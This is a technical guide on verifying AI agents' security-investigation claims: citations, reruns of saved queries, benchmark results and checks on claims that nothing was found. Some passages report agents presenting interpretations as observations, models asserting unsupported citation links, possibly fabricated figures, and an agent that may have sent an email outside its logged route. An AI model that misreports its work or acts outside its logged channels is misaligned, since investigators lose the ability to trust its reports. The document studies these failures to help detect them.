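### What a usable citation contains

For claim 1, a citation that both a program and a person can follow would contain:

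- **Source:** the Security log of FS-07, with the name of the SIEM table that stores it.
- **Record identifier:** the number, or combination of values, that picks out this one entry.
- **Fields and values:** event number 4624, account svc-backup and address 10.4.8.22, each exactly as stored.
- **Time with zone:** the full date and 02:14:07 UTC.

The time zone matters because some systems log local time. If the company's firewall runs an hour ahead of UTC, a connection it logs at 03:10 happened at 02:10 UTC, before the logon, and could not have been part of that session. ISO 8601 allows a time without a zone, so a format check may not catch the omission. In *Executive Summary*, the findings have times such as 2020-09-19T03:40:49, and only the narrative mentions UTC, so somebody who copies a finding into a ticket loses the time zone.

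Only claim 1 of the six can be supported by a single citation like this. Claim 2 needs a citation for each of its two records, and claims 3 and 4 need a citation to the query they are based on.

Claim 5 can cite the records that the agent reasoned from, but log records don't have a field for theft. According to the documentation for *witness*, agents tend to guess field names such as "malicious" or "verdict", and the program rejects any that the record doesn't contain. These rejections are useful to a reviewer because they often mean that the agent tried to present an interpretation as an observation.

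*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, separates the agent's citation of a source from a later judgement that the source supports the claim. If a report stores only one kind of link, readers can't tell from the link whether a reviewer has checked the citation.

### Records without a stable identifier

Some log stores give every record its own identifier, such as the _ItemId column that Microsoft documents for Azure Monitor, its cloud logging service. But the ReportId column in Microsoft's table of device events comes from a counter that repeats, so Microsoft tells users to combine it with the device name and timestamp to identify an event. A citation that gives only the ReportId could match several events, and a program that takes the first match may reject a true claim or accept a false one.

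Column names can differ as well. The device column is DeviceName in that documentation but ComputerName in Microsoft's documentation for a related table on its Chinese site. It is safest to save the column names that the table had when the agent queried it.

Data from a phone or disk often comes from many separate databases, with no shared numbering. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, assign each row a unique identifier, or UID, when they export the data:

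UID = first 8 characters of SHA-256(device ID + file path + database name) + "_" + table + "_" + row number

In the paper's example, a WhatsApp database called msgstore.db comes from a device with the ID A1B2C3D4E5F6G7H8. SHA-256, a standard hash function, converts the device ID, path and database name into a hash that begins with 788492af, so row 42 of the "messages" table gets the unique identifier (UID) 788492af_messages_42. The same row in a copy of the database in another folder would get a different UID.

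Eight characters of a SHA-256 hash allow about 4.3 billion values. The phone data in the study contained 2,864 databases, so the chance that any two share those eight characters is about 0.1%. With a hundred such phones, at least one clash would be almost certain, although it would cause confusion only if the table name and row number also matched. Keeping the whole hash would remove the problem with almost no downside.

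A more serious weakness is that the hash covers the database's location but not its contents. If someone changes row 42, its UID stays the same, and if someone exports the database again after rows have been deleted, row 42 may be a different message. *witness* handles this better by deriving each tool call's identifier from the tool, its settings and a hash of its output, and each record's identifier from the tool call. If the output changes, the identifiers change too, and old citations no longer match any record.

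A value can also be wrong even when its UID is correct. Khatiwala and colleagues use a language model to clean the exported rows, which includes correcting inconsistencies and reconstructing missing values, and each cleaned value keeps the UID of its source row. In one of their examples, the address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com in a Snapchat record becomes heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, which is two letters shorter. The cleaned version has a confidence score of 10, the highest possible.

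The missing letters may be the model's mistake or a typing error in the paper. Either way, an investigator who requested records for the shorter address would be asking about someone else's account. Checking the UID alone would miss the error, because the UID leads to the right row. An export should therefore keep the original value next to any cleaned one, so that the address can be compared with the original field.

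### The evidence-binding study

Short labels cause a related problem, because a reviewer can't use a citation such as "source 3" or "in-3" without the table that links the label to a record. In the October 2026 study by Yun and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly guessed at the missing link in 28 cases. Those cases were part of a larger experiment with 64 cases and a second reader, GPT-5.6 Luna.

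Each case concerned one action by a payment agent and one value that the agent had used in it, such as an account number. The agent had been told to list the labels of the inputs it relied on in a field called Basis. The two models then acted as investigators, reading a packet of evidence and answering three questions:

- **Q1:** Does the value occur in the user's own request?
- **Q2:** Which earlier records contain the value?
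- **Q3:** Which of those records does the Basis field cite?

Q2 has an exact definition. For a value s and an action a, the correct answer is the set

H(s, a) = {address of e : e is an external record from before a, and s occurs in e}

where an address is a record's location in the saved run. For Q3, let B be the set of labels in the Basis field, and let m(b) be the address that the table gives for label b. The correct answer is then

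J(s, a) = H(s, a) ∩ {m(b) : b is in B}

The symbol ∩ means the addresses in both sets, so a record belongs in the answer only if it contains the value and the agent cited it.

#### How the study scored answers

An ordinary accuracy score compares each answer with the complete log. Yun and colleagues also compared it with the answer that the packet justified. If y is the reader's answer, v is the justified answer and ⊥ means abstention, then for each case:

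- **Grounded correctness:** G = 1 if y = v, and 0 otherwise.
- **Supported definite correctness:** D = 1 if y = v and y ≠ ⊥, and 0 otherwise.
- **Unsupported assertion:** U = 1 if y gives a definite answer that the packet leaves open, or names evidence that the packet doesn't support, and 0 otherwise.

A justified abstention has G = 1 and D = 0, so the number of justified abstentions is the total of G minus the total of D. U is not simply the opposite of G, because a reader who names only one of two correct records gives a wrong answer without asserting anything unsupported.

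The case rcase-001 shows how the scores work. The agent read a bill, and the result, stored at act-01.result, contained the recipient's account number, UK12345678901234567890. In its next action, the agent sent money to that account and filled the Basis field with the label in-3. One packet contained the tool log and the agent's description of what it did. The other contained the same material plus a table with a row linking in-3 to act-01.result.

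The justified answer to Q1 is to abstain in both versions, because neither packet includes the user's request. The answer to Q2 is act-01.result in both. The result of the transfer repeats the account number but doesn't count, because it didn't exist before the transfer. For Q3, the justified answer is act-01.result with the table and to abstain without it, because nothing in the packet without the table establishes what in-3 refers to.

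Sonnet answered Q3 with act-01.result both times. The answer scores G = 0, D = 0 and U = 1 without the table, and G = 1, D = 1 and U = 0 with it.

#### What the table changed

These are the Q3 results for the 28 cases that depended on the table:

| Reader | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported definite answers | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
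| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Sonnet answered Q2 correctly in all 64 cases without the table, so it could identify exactly which records contained the value. Its 26 unsupported assertions came from treating a likely source as the cited one, not from misreading the log.

Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the table's benefit. When the researchers added the table, the number of Sonnet's Q3 answers that matched the complete log rose only from 46 to 49 across all 64 cases, while the number of grounded answers rose from 26 to 49. For Luna, matching answers rose from 43 to 49 and grounded answers from 38 to 49. With the study's 13 tasks weighted equally, the gain in grounded answers was about 32 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 15 to 51) and 14 for Luna (0.3 to 30).

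A second model would have been a poor safeguard because, without the table, both readers gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Anyone comparing the two answers would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

The agent's own account also led readers to guess. In an earlier round with the same cases, the researchers supplied only the tool log, without the Basis field, and both readers correctly abstained on Q3 every time. When the researchers added the agent's account but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet 28. The account did not help either reader find the value. Luna's correct answers to Q2 fell from 60 to 55, and Sonnet's fell from 64 to 63.

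Yun and colleagues also replaced labels such as in-3 with random strings, in case the number hinted at the record's position. When the table was absent, using random strings lowered Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26, so renaming the labels does not make up for removing the table.

#### Errors that remained, and a program that made none

Even with the table, each reader got 15 of the 64 Q3 answers wrong. With the random labels, Luna got 16 wrong and Sonnet 12. In 21 of these 58 errors, the reader abstained although the packet contained the answer. In 26, it added a record that didn't belong, and in six it left out a required record. None of the answers named a record that didn't exist, so checking only that the cited records exist would not have caught any of these errors.

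The researchers gave the same packets to a short conventional program that matched text and looked up labels in the table. It answered all 64 cases correctly under every condition. Without the table, it gave 36 definite answers and abstained in the other 28. With the table, it gave 64 definite answers. In 24 it named at least one record, in 22 it reported that no record met both conditions, and in 18 it reported that the agent had left no Basis field.

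The perfect score partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers chose questions that exact matching can settle and derived the reference answers mechanically. Still, every citation check involves such questions, and a program answers them faster, more cheaply and more reliably than either model. It makes sense to leave the lookups to a program and use a model, if at all, for questions that require judgement.

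The study's cases all came from one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part, so the results don't show how much time the table would save or how many errors it would prevent in real casework. The researchers removed the table on purpose, so the results also don't show how often real systems lose it. Each reader answered each question once per condition, with its reasoning mode switched off. Newer models that reason before answering might guess less and read the table better.

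The missing table matters most when several records fit the claim. If svc-backup logs on to FS-07 from 10.4.8.22 every night, a reviewer who sees only "source 3" can find a matching logon but can't tell whether it is the one the agent meant. If only one record fits, the reviewer can cite it directly, and claim 1 is then supported whatever the label referred to. The easiest solution is to export the table with the report. If the system never saved the table, nobody can reconstruct it with certainty.

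### What a matching citation cannot show

A citation check compares a claim with a record, so it can't show that the record is true. The logon record for claim 1 establishes that FS-07 logged a successful logon by svc-backup, but not who was using the account or whether the server's clock was right. Intruders can also write text they choose into some logs. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction in its example of a user who supposedly approved an action, when the record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that user's account.

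An intact log can also be incomplete. In another example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, an agent's log is signed and hash-chained: each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a change to one entry can be detected from the next. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

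The developer of *witness* found a similar gap in the program's own hash chain. If someone deletes the most recent entries along with the records they refer to, the rest of the chain still passes verification, because nothing in it shows how long it used to be. The program now compares the chain with the last report it issued, which can reveal a deletion made after that report.

A citation check also can't show that a true record justifies the conclusion. In the practice intrusion that *witness* uses as a demonstration, a clean workstation connects to an internal proxy, a machine that forwards other computers' web traffic, at 172.16.4.10 on port 8080. An agent could wrongly report this as contact with an attacker's server, and every field would still match. The program rejects the claim only because it runs a separate refutation test (see "Testing whether the evidence supports the interpretation").

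A compromised workstation in the same case had connections to the same proxy. According to vinayvobbili, an agent saw only internal addresses and at first concluded that there was no contact with an outside attacker, but the attacker's traffic was leaving through the proxy. A field comparison would have confirmed the address the agent reported, even though the agent's conclusion was wrong.

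## Saving queries so that a reviewer can rerun them

The agent got the 1.8 GB in claim 3 from a query that added up the sizes of many connections. No single log record contains that figure, so a reviewer has to rerun the query to check it. This is easy if the agent's software saved the query and its settings. If the report gives only the result, the reviewer mostly has to guess what they were.

Listing the queries in the report is a good start. Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM, does this in its own SOC. Its agent's report template has a field for the text of every query the agent ran. But the language model fills in that field, so it could leave a query out or misquote one. The template also asks for a comma-separated list, and queries in Elastic's language often contain commas, so it can be unclear where one query ends and the next begins. A log that the software keeps, like the one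 in *mulder*, avoids both problems.

### What to save

Here is a query for claim 3 in SQL, the most common database language. The table, the date and FS-07's address (10.4.8.15) are fictional, like the rest of the case. Text after two dashes is a comment.

```sql
SELECT SUM(bytes_out) AS total_bytes            -- bytes that FS-07 sent
FROM firewall_connections                       -- one record per finished connection
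WHERE src_ip = '10.4.8.15'                      -- FS-07
  AND dst_ip = '203.0.113.10'                   -- the outside address
  AND end_time >= '2026-11-12 02:14:07+00:00'   -- time of the logon, in UTC
  AND end_time <  '2026-11-12 06:00:00+00:00';  -- end of the period, in UTC
```

This query returns a single total. The software should also save the connections included in that total, which it can get by replacing the first line with `SELECT connection_id, end_time, received_at, bytes_out`. The received_at column shows when the SIEM stored each record, and a reviewer will need it if the total changes later.

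| Item to save | For claim 3 | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The query above | "Outbound traffic from FS-07" could describe many different queries |
| Start and end, with time zone | 02:14:07 to 06:00:00 UTC on 12 November 2026 | "The last 24 hours" means something else tomorrow |
| Data source and version of its fields | firewall_connections, with the field list of 1 October 2026 | An update may change what bytes_out measures |
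| Parameters | None, because the text contains all the values | A query with blanks in it can't run |
| Row limit | None | A limit can hide records without causing an error |
| Identity and permissions | Account soc-agent, with access to all firewalls | Another account may see fewer records |
| Time of execution | 12 November 2026, 08:30 UTC | Records that arrived later could not have been in the result |
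| Row count | 42 connections | It gives a quick first comparison |
| Hash of the sorted result | SHA-256 of the 42 records, sorted by connection_id | It reveals a change in any value |

The records have to be sorted before hashing because a database may return them in a different order each time, which would change the hash. The software also has to write numbers and times in a fixed format. If the hashes match, the reviewer has exactly the records the agent had. If they don't, one record or all of them could differ, and the reviewer needs the saved records to find out.

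Parameter values are easy to lose when a query is saved. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, a model wrote a query that ends with "WHERE ts BETWEEN ? AND ? ORDER BY ts LIMIT ?". The software replaces the question marks with values when it runs the query, so the text alone doesn't show the period or the row limit. The system also saves the results and counts how many queries in each run worked and how many returned anything.

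### Why an honest rerun can give a different result

A log store keeps changing after the agent has queried it. Records can arrive hours late, for example from a laptop that was offline or a firewall with a backlog. The store also deletes old records when their retention period ends, so a query that found 42 connections in November may find none in March.

Some queries cover a different period each time they run. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in KQL (Kusto Query Language), which analysts use to search Microsoft's security products. The query uses `ago(7d)` to cover the seven days before it runs. An agent that writes such a query should replace that expression with fixed dates before saving the query.

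When a query matches more records than its row limit allows and doesn't specify a sort order, the database may return a different set of records each time. Some systems answer large queries from a sample of the records, so the total is an estimate that can vary between runs.

The other common causes are changed fields and missing permissions. An update may rename a field, convert it to another unit or start counting something extra. A reviewer whose account can't see one of the company's firewalls will get a smaller total, often without any warning.

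#### Example: 1.8 GB becomes 2.1 GB

Suppose a reviewer reruns the query for claim 3 on 13 November and gets 2.1 GB from 49 connections. The figure in the report may look invented, but the reviewer can find out:

1. The reviewer opens the original tool call, which has 42 connections and a total of 1.8 GB. The agent therefore reported what the query returned.
2. The reviewer compares the saved connections with the new ones. All 42 are still there with the same sizes, and seven new ones add 0.3 GB.
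3. The reviewer looks at received_at for the seven new connections. All of them reached the SIEM after 08:30 UTC on 12 November, when the agent ran its query.
4. The reviewer reruns the query for only the records that had arrived by 08:30. It returns 42 connections and 1.8 GB, and the hash matches.

Claim 3 was accurate when the agent wrote it but is now out of date. The report should give the new figure, 2.1 GB, and the date of the new query. It should also keep the old figure and its date, because people may have made decisions based on the old figure.

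A fabricated figure would usually fail at the first step because the log has no such tool call or shows that the call returned a different total. If the agent's software kept no log, the fourth step can still help, since an invented figure is unlikely to match the total for 08:30. Without a log or arrival times, the reviewer can't tell whether the figure was fabricated or some records arrived late.

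A mismatch at the fourth step doesn't prove fabrication either. If the seven extra connections had reached the SIEM at 05:00, late arrival could not explain the difference, but the agent's account might have lacked access to one firewall. Differences in units can also cause smaller mismatches than this one. For example, software that counts in powers of 1,024 would display 1.93 GB as 1.8.

### Keeping a copy of the data

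Filtering by arrival time can remove records that came in later, but the team needs a copy of the original records to recover any that the store has deleted or changed.

A snapshot is a copy of a whole table or disk at one moment. A reviewer can use it to correct the agent's query as well as rerun it, because it also contains the records the query missed. A snapshot of a large SIEM takes a lot of storage, so few teams will want one for every alert.

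An export is a copy of selected records. The 42 connections behind claim 3 would fit in a small file, and a reviewer could still add them up years later. But the export won't contain any connection that the query wrongly left out, so for an important claim it makes sense to export a wider set, such as everything FS-07 sent that week. The extra records may include personal data, so the company has to decide who can read the export and when to delete it.

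A hash shows whether an export has changed, as long as nobody who can edit the export can also replace the hash. A team that saved only the hash can detect a change but can't restore the original.

An append-only log of tool calls shows what the agent ran and when, but it may hold only a hash of each response. When *witness* imports a response from an outside service, it keeps every value in full, along with a hash of the raw response. It also stores each record twice, once in its hash chain and once in a searchable table. Its verify-chain command compares the two copies, because otherwise someone could delete an inconvenient record from the table without breaking the chain.

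### Queries that run but answer the wrong question

A rerun can confirm that a query returns 1.8 GB, but the query may not measure what the claim describes. The query for claim 3 could go wrong in several ways:

- **Wrong field:** bytes_in measures what FS-07 received. During a large upload that might be only a few dozen megabytes, so the transfer would look harmless.
- **Wrong join:** a join combines records from two tables. To find the program that sent the data, the agent might join connections to process records. If it matches them only by server, and PowerShell started three times that night, every connection appears three times and the total becomes 5.4 GB.
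- **A filter that drops relevant records:** the query above counts connections that finished before 06:00. A transfer that ran until 06:20 would be missing.
- **Duplicates:** if the traffic passed through two firewalls and both logged it, the total is 3.6 GB. Removing connections of equal size is not a safe fix, because backup software may send data in equal blocks.

All of these errors survive a rerun, with a matching row count and hash.

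Muzammil and colleagues provide an apparently unintended example. In their introduction, they answer the question "which devices connected to 89.12.55.1 in the last week" with a query that filters on LocalIP, the device's own address, so it finds devices that connected *from* 89.12.55.1. The query also keeps only each device's latest successful connection before applying that filter, so it would miss a device that used the address on Monday and a different one on Tuesday. A busy reviewer could easily approve the query because it looks reasonable.

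To catch such errors, the reviewer has to compare the query with the claim, condition by condition, and look at a few of the underlying records. If the claim is important, the reviewer should also write a second query from the claim without copying the agent's. The team can also run the agent's query on a small test table that has a known total and includes a duplicate record and a connection that continues past the end of the period. These checks take longer than a rerun but find errors that a rerun can't.

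### How often models write wrong queries

No good general figure exists for how often AI-generated queries work, because studies measure success differently. Whether a query runs is the easiest thing to measure. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) tested queries for two commercial SIEMs, IBM QRadar and Google SecOps. Nearly all the queries from unaided models needed manual changes before they would run. When the system gave the models relevant example queries and the rules of the query language, 88% ran unchanged, but some of those could still have answered the wrong question.

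Muzammil and colleagues went further by comparing model-written KQL with human-written reference queries for 230 questions. They used five scores, each from 0 to 1:

| What the score measures | GPT-5 alone | Best two-model system |
|---|---|---|
| The query follows the rules of KQL | 0.900 | 0.987 |
| Every column exists in the tables used | 0.700 | 0.906 |
| The query reads the right tables | 0.700 | 0.659 |
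| It filters on the right columns | 0.404 | 0.537 |
| It filters for the right values | 0.520 | 0.562 |

In the two-model system, a small model drafts the query and Gemini 2.0 Flash corrects it using a list of tables and columns. Nearly all of the system's queries were valid KQL, but their filters often differed from those in the reference queries.

For columns and values, the score is the number of items that both queries use, divided by the number that either uses:

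J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In one example about phishing emails, the reference query filters on three columns and the model's query filters on two of them, so the column score is 2/3. The model's query omits a condition on the email policy, so it would return emails that the analyst wanted to exclude. The table score is 1 because both queries read the same table.

An extra condition lowers the score even when the condition is correct, so a low score does not always mean a wrong answer. When GPT-5 received the list of tables and columns, the share of valid queries rose from 0.700 to 0.861, while the table score fell from 0.700 to 0.283. Muzammil and colleagues attribute part of that drop to the strictness of the comparison. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

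In one experiment, when a small model was explicitly told to use only columns from the supplied list, the share of queries with valid columns fell from 0.753 to 0.600. As with the Quote Rule in *Holmes*, it is safer to have code check the columns.

Comparing the results of queries is fairer than comparing their text, because two differently worded queries can be equivalent. *RulePilot* (2025) runs model-written detection rules as searches in Splunk, a widely used SIEM, and counts a success only if the search returns the logs that a simulated attack produced. *Jackal* (2025) runs each query on a snapshot of data from Jira, a program for tracking work, and checks whether it returns the same records as the reference query. This check can still overstate a model's accuracy, since a query with a missing condition passes if the condition makes no difference in that snapshot.

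A security team rarely has a reference query, but it can adapt the method for queries it uses often. The team can run a harmless simulated attack, record what it did, and check whether the query finds the recorded activity.

*CTI-REALM* (2026) measures how well models turn threat reports into detection rules, a related task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of 16 model configurations, at 0.637 out of 1, and running queries was one of the areas where models differed most. More reasoning did not always help. The researchers suspect that models with large reasoning budgets sometimes abandoned a query strategy that was working.

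#### ExCyTIn-Bench

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find an answer through a series of queries, which is closer to a real investigation. Its data consists of 57 log tables from a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, on Microsoft's cloud, and includes ordinary background activity and eight simulated attacks modelled on real ones.

To write the questions, the researchers drew a graph for each attack that links every alert to the accounts, addresses and files it mentions. Each question starts from one alert and asks for an item linked to another, and the shortest path between them serves as a model solution. This produced 7,542 questions, of which 589 form the test.

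The agent gets an SQL database and up to 25 steps. It has to find out for itself which columns the tables have. The environment limits how many rows and characters each query returns.

A correct final answer scores 1. A wrong answer can still earn credit if it contains results from earlier steps of the model solution. For a solution with n steps, the score is then

r = Σ 0.4ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum covers each intermediate step i whose result appears in the answer. With a four-step solution, an agent that reports the results of steps 2 and 3 but misses the final answer scores 0.16 + 0.40 = 0.56. An average of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the agent answered 60% of the questions correctly.

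Microsoft (2025) reported in October that GPT-5 led with 56.2%. In the 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.5 leads with 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Opus 4.5 is now about a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

Across models, the share of queries that succeeded correlated with the score at 0.86. Better models are probably better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the score depends on writing valid queries. But Wu and colleagues say the main difficulty is modelling the database accurately enough to write valid queries.

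Their example of a typical run also shows which errors an agent is likely to correct. After an error message or an empty result, the agent revised its query. A query that returns a plausible but wrong total gives no such signal, and that is the kind of error that matters for claim 3. (An empty result can also mislead, as "Checking claims that nothing was found" explains.)

Scores depend heavily on whether the database includes alerts, in which other security tools have already picked out suspicious events. GPT-4o, an old model, scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. The questions came from the alerts, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to raw logs.

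Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, found a similar gap on 84 of the questions. The best model, alias3-max from the security company Alias Robotics, got 72.6% right with the alert tables and 39.3% with raw logs. Only exact answers counted, with no partial credit, so these percentages aren't comparable with Wu and colleagues' scores. A team whose agent works mostly from raw logs should expect worse results than a headline score suggests, and should check more of its queries.

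### Prepared queries or free-form queries

A team can prepare some queries in advance so that it has fewer to check. For claim 3, a prepared query would have blanks for the source, destination, start and end. An experienced analyst tests the query once, including for duplicates, and the agent only fills in the blanks. The reviewer then compares four values with the claim instead of reading a new query.

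The system in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* uses both prepared queries and one free-form query that the model writes. The prepared queries list, for example, the most frequent alerts or the addresses that caused most of them. Software restricts the free-form query to reading a single table and requires a row limit. Every SQL query covers a fixed period, which in the experiment runs from 25 minutes before the alert to 5 minutes after it.

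The row limit, between one and five, is low enough to mislead. In the paper's example, the model describes its free-form query as a quick sample of raw records, but the query sorts by time before applying the limit. It therefore returns at most the five earliest records in the half hour, which may all predate the attack. A reviewer who saw only the result would have no reason to suspect this.

The researchers ran each of four models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on harmless logs. On the attack logs, 81% to 100% of the verdicts were correct with the full system, and none were correct without it. This doesn't show which kind of query works better, because the comparison system ran no follow-up queries and had only an initial summary. The researchers recorded whether each free-form query ran and returned anything, but they did not compare verdicts with and without free-form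 queries. They also used only one attack scenario and one imagined alert.

Elastic's rule is to use a fixed query when only a value or two changes each time, because that is faster and cheaper than using an agent. Agreement between its agents' verdicts and its analysts' decisions rose from 60% to 92% after several changes, including prepared lookups of user details and past cases. Elastic made the changes together, so the lookups' share of the gain is unknown.

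Prepared queries are probably the better default for totals and other routine checks. Their main drawback is that they may miss traces of an attack that nobody anticipated, so agents still need free-form queries, and reviewers should read those first. An error in a prepared query also affects every report that uses it, so the team must save each prepared query's version along with its name. In the alert study, the model's example plan includes a query called timeline_alerts that is missing from the paper's list of available queries, so the name alone would not be enough to rerun it.

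### Rerunning a query, replaying a case and running the agent again

Rerunning a query tests one result against the data source. The replay command in *witness* repeats a whole recorded case from saved tool outputs, without the data source or the agent. It starts with an empty store and does the following:

1. It finds each saved output by its hash, so a renamed file still works and an altered one counts as missing.
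2. It turns the outputs into records again and repeats any decoding.
3. It resubmits every finding, including those that the program rejected the first time.
4. It compares the last hash in the new chain with the last hash in the old one.

The hashes can match because *witness* doesn't use the clock or a counter to number anything. In a demonstration with thirteen claims, the replay reproduced all three accepted findings, all ten rejections and the report, byte for byte. A known weakness is that if the program withdrew a finding and then accepted new ones, the replay may end with a different hash even though nobody tampered with the case.

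A successful replay shows that the report follows from the saved outputs and the program's rules, but not that the saved outputs were complete. In the same practice intrusion, *witness* does not name www.venetodns.trade as the attacker's server, although that is the correct answer, because nothing in the saved outputs ties the name to a program that ran. Logs on the disk might have supplied more evidence, but nobody had exported them, so every replay will give the same result.

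A related command, verify-report, separately checks whether a report is the one the program issued and whether its contents still hold. For claim 3, an unaltered report with the old total would pass the first check. It would fail the second only if someone had added the late records to the store and the program had recalculated the total.

Running the agent again is a test of stability. The agent may choose different queries and reach a different conclusion, even when the data hasn't changed. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), a study of model-written search code, ran each condition five times to measure this variation and scored accuracy separately. ("Measuring what a checking procedure catches and misses" discusses the variation between *mulder*'s runs.)

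A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. In the alert study, Gemma 3 received only the initial summary of the attack logs and called them harmless in all 100 runs. GPT-5-mini with the full system was right about the attack every time, but it answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless logs.

Repeated runs can produce a right answer that a single run misses, but someone still has to recognise it. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to three attempts at each question and kept the highest-scoring one, which raised its average score from 0.354 to 0.563. They could identify the best attempt because they had the answers. A reviewer who doesn't have the answers, and whose agent reports 1.8 GB in one run and 3.6 GB in the next, should compare the two queries and might find that one counted traffic from both firewalls.

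## Checking claims that nothing was found

Claim 4, that no other host contacted 203.0.113.10, is based on a search that returned nothing, so there is no record to cite. Rerunning the search proves little, because a search with a mistyped address would also return nothing every time. The search supports the claim only if it would have found a connection if one existed.

The phrase "no evidence of" does not show whether anyone looked. For example, the statement "no evidence of other affected hosts" is accurate even if nobody checked other hosts.

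In 2023, an attacker downloaded files from the customer-support system of Okta, which manages logins for other companies. Bradbury (2023) explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that Okta investigated for 14 days without finding the downloads in its logs. The investigators were checking the events logged when someone opens a file from a support case, but the attacker had used a separate Files tab, which produces a different event. Okta found the downloads after BeyondTrust, an affected customer, supplied an IP address that the attacker had used. The results still lacked the attacker's last few hours because some records arrived late. When Okta reran the query, it recovered those hours and found more stolen files.

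### Why a search can return nothing

| Cause | How it could affect claim 4 | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity was never logged | A branch office's firewall doesn't log outgoing connections | Look for any record from that firewall |
| Logging stopped for a while | A firewall sent nothing to the SIEM from 01:00 to 05:00 | Count its records for each hour |
| The records are gone | The store keeps seven days, and the contact was nine days ago | Find the oldest record |
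| Wrong name or field | The query looks for an address in a column of domain names | Search for something known to be there |
| Wrong time zone | The query covers 02:00 to 06:00 local time instead of UTC | Compare a known event's time in both |
| The query failed | The SIEM timed out, and the agent's software passed on an empty list | Read the status of the saved tool call |
| The result was cut off | A limit of 20 rows returned only FS-07's own connections | Compare the row count with the limit |

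Missing data is common in real investigations. Poor logging hindered 18% of the cases Cisco Talos (2026) handled in the first quarter of 2026. In a few, the attackers had deleted logs or uninstalled the monitoring software. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases and reports that problems with log retention doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. These companies had called in incident responders, so they may have had worse logs than most.

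Retention can also differ within one product. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), endpoint monitoring tools often keep alerts for 180 days or more but keep the detailed activity behind them for only 7 to 30 days. An agent could find a three-month-old alert, search for related activity and get nothing because the activity records had expired.

A logging outage may cause no other symptoms. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft lost some security logs from several products, including its SIEM, Sentinel, over more than two weeks in September 2024. According to the customer notice that Business Insider quoted, a bug in a monitoring agent caused the loss, and customer-facing services stayed up.

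A system may also fail to log events that its documentation lists as logged. Datadog Security Labs found that some administrative changes in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, produced no log events, although Microsoft had documented them as logged.

### Checking claim 4 step by step

**1. State the search.** Suppose the agent ran this query:

```sql
SELECT src_ip, COUNT(*) AS connections
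FROM firewall_connections
WHERE dst_ip = '203.0.113.10'
  AND src_ip <> '10.4.8.15'                     -- leave out FS-07
  AND end_time >= '2026-11-12 02:14:07+00:00'
  AND end_time <  '2026-11-12 06:00:00+00:00'
GROUP BY src_ip;
```

An empty result means that no connection in the table from any other source to that address ended within those four hours. Claim 4 is much broader because it has no time limit and covers every host.

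**2. Confirming that the source was recording.** The reviewer counts the records from each firewall for each hour and looks for gaps. The reviewer then checks which hosts each firewall serves, though the company's list of machines may be incomplete. Mandiant finds that such lists often omit routers and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines).

Shared addresses can also make a query miss activity. In one of Mandiant's cases, all the cloud-bound traffic from a compromised part of the network appeared to come from a single address. If FS-07's traffic were logged that way, the condition that excludes FS-07 would also exclude traffic from the other machines that share its address.

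The reviewer might find that the firewalls serving 700 of the company's 1,000 hosts recorded without a gap, while those serving the other 300 sent no data.

**3. Run a control query.** A control query is a search that must return something if the method works. Here the reviewer deletes the line that excludes FS-07. The query should now return FS-07 with 49 connections, the total after the late records arrived. An empty result would mean that the original search could not have found anything, and a lower count might point to a wrong time zone or a row limit.

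This control tests only the firewall that FS-07 uses. For each of the other firewalls, the reviewer needs a different event that certainly happened, such as an hourly software-update check. A test connection made today would not show that the firewall was logging on 12 November.

**4. Widen the search.** The attacker may have used another machine days before reaching FS-07, so the reviewer extends the period back to 5 November. The table contains only finished connections, so the reviewer has to look up any that are still open on the firewall itself. Records of domain lookups and endpoint activity may cover hosts that the firewall logs don't. The reviewer checks 10.4.8.22 first, because svc-backup logged on from there.

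**5. Report what the search established.** For claim 4, that might be:

> A search of firewall records for 700 of 1,000 hosts from 5 to 12 November 2026 (UTC) found no connections to 203.0.113.10 from hosts other than FS-07. No firewall records were available for the other 300 hosts.

This is less reassuring than "no other host contacted that address", but the response team now knows which 300 hosts to check next. Most of the work is in the second step, and a team can do some of it in advance by keeping a list of which hosts each log source covers and, as Mandiant recommends, setting an alert for when a source stops sending records.

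### "Not found" and "not searched"

The FS-07 agent never searched the company's email. If it had written "no evidence of phishing", the sentence would have looked just like the result of a thorough search. A reader would have had to open the saved tool calls to find out that the agent hadn't searched.

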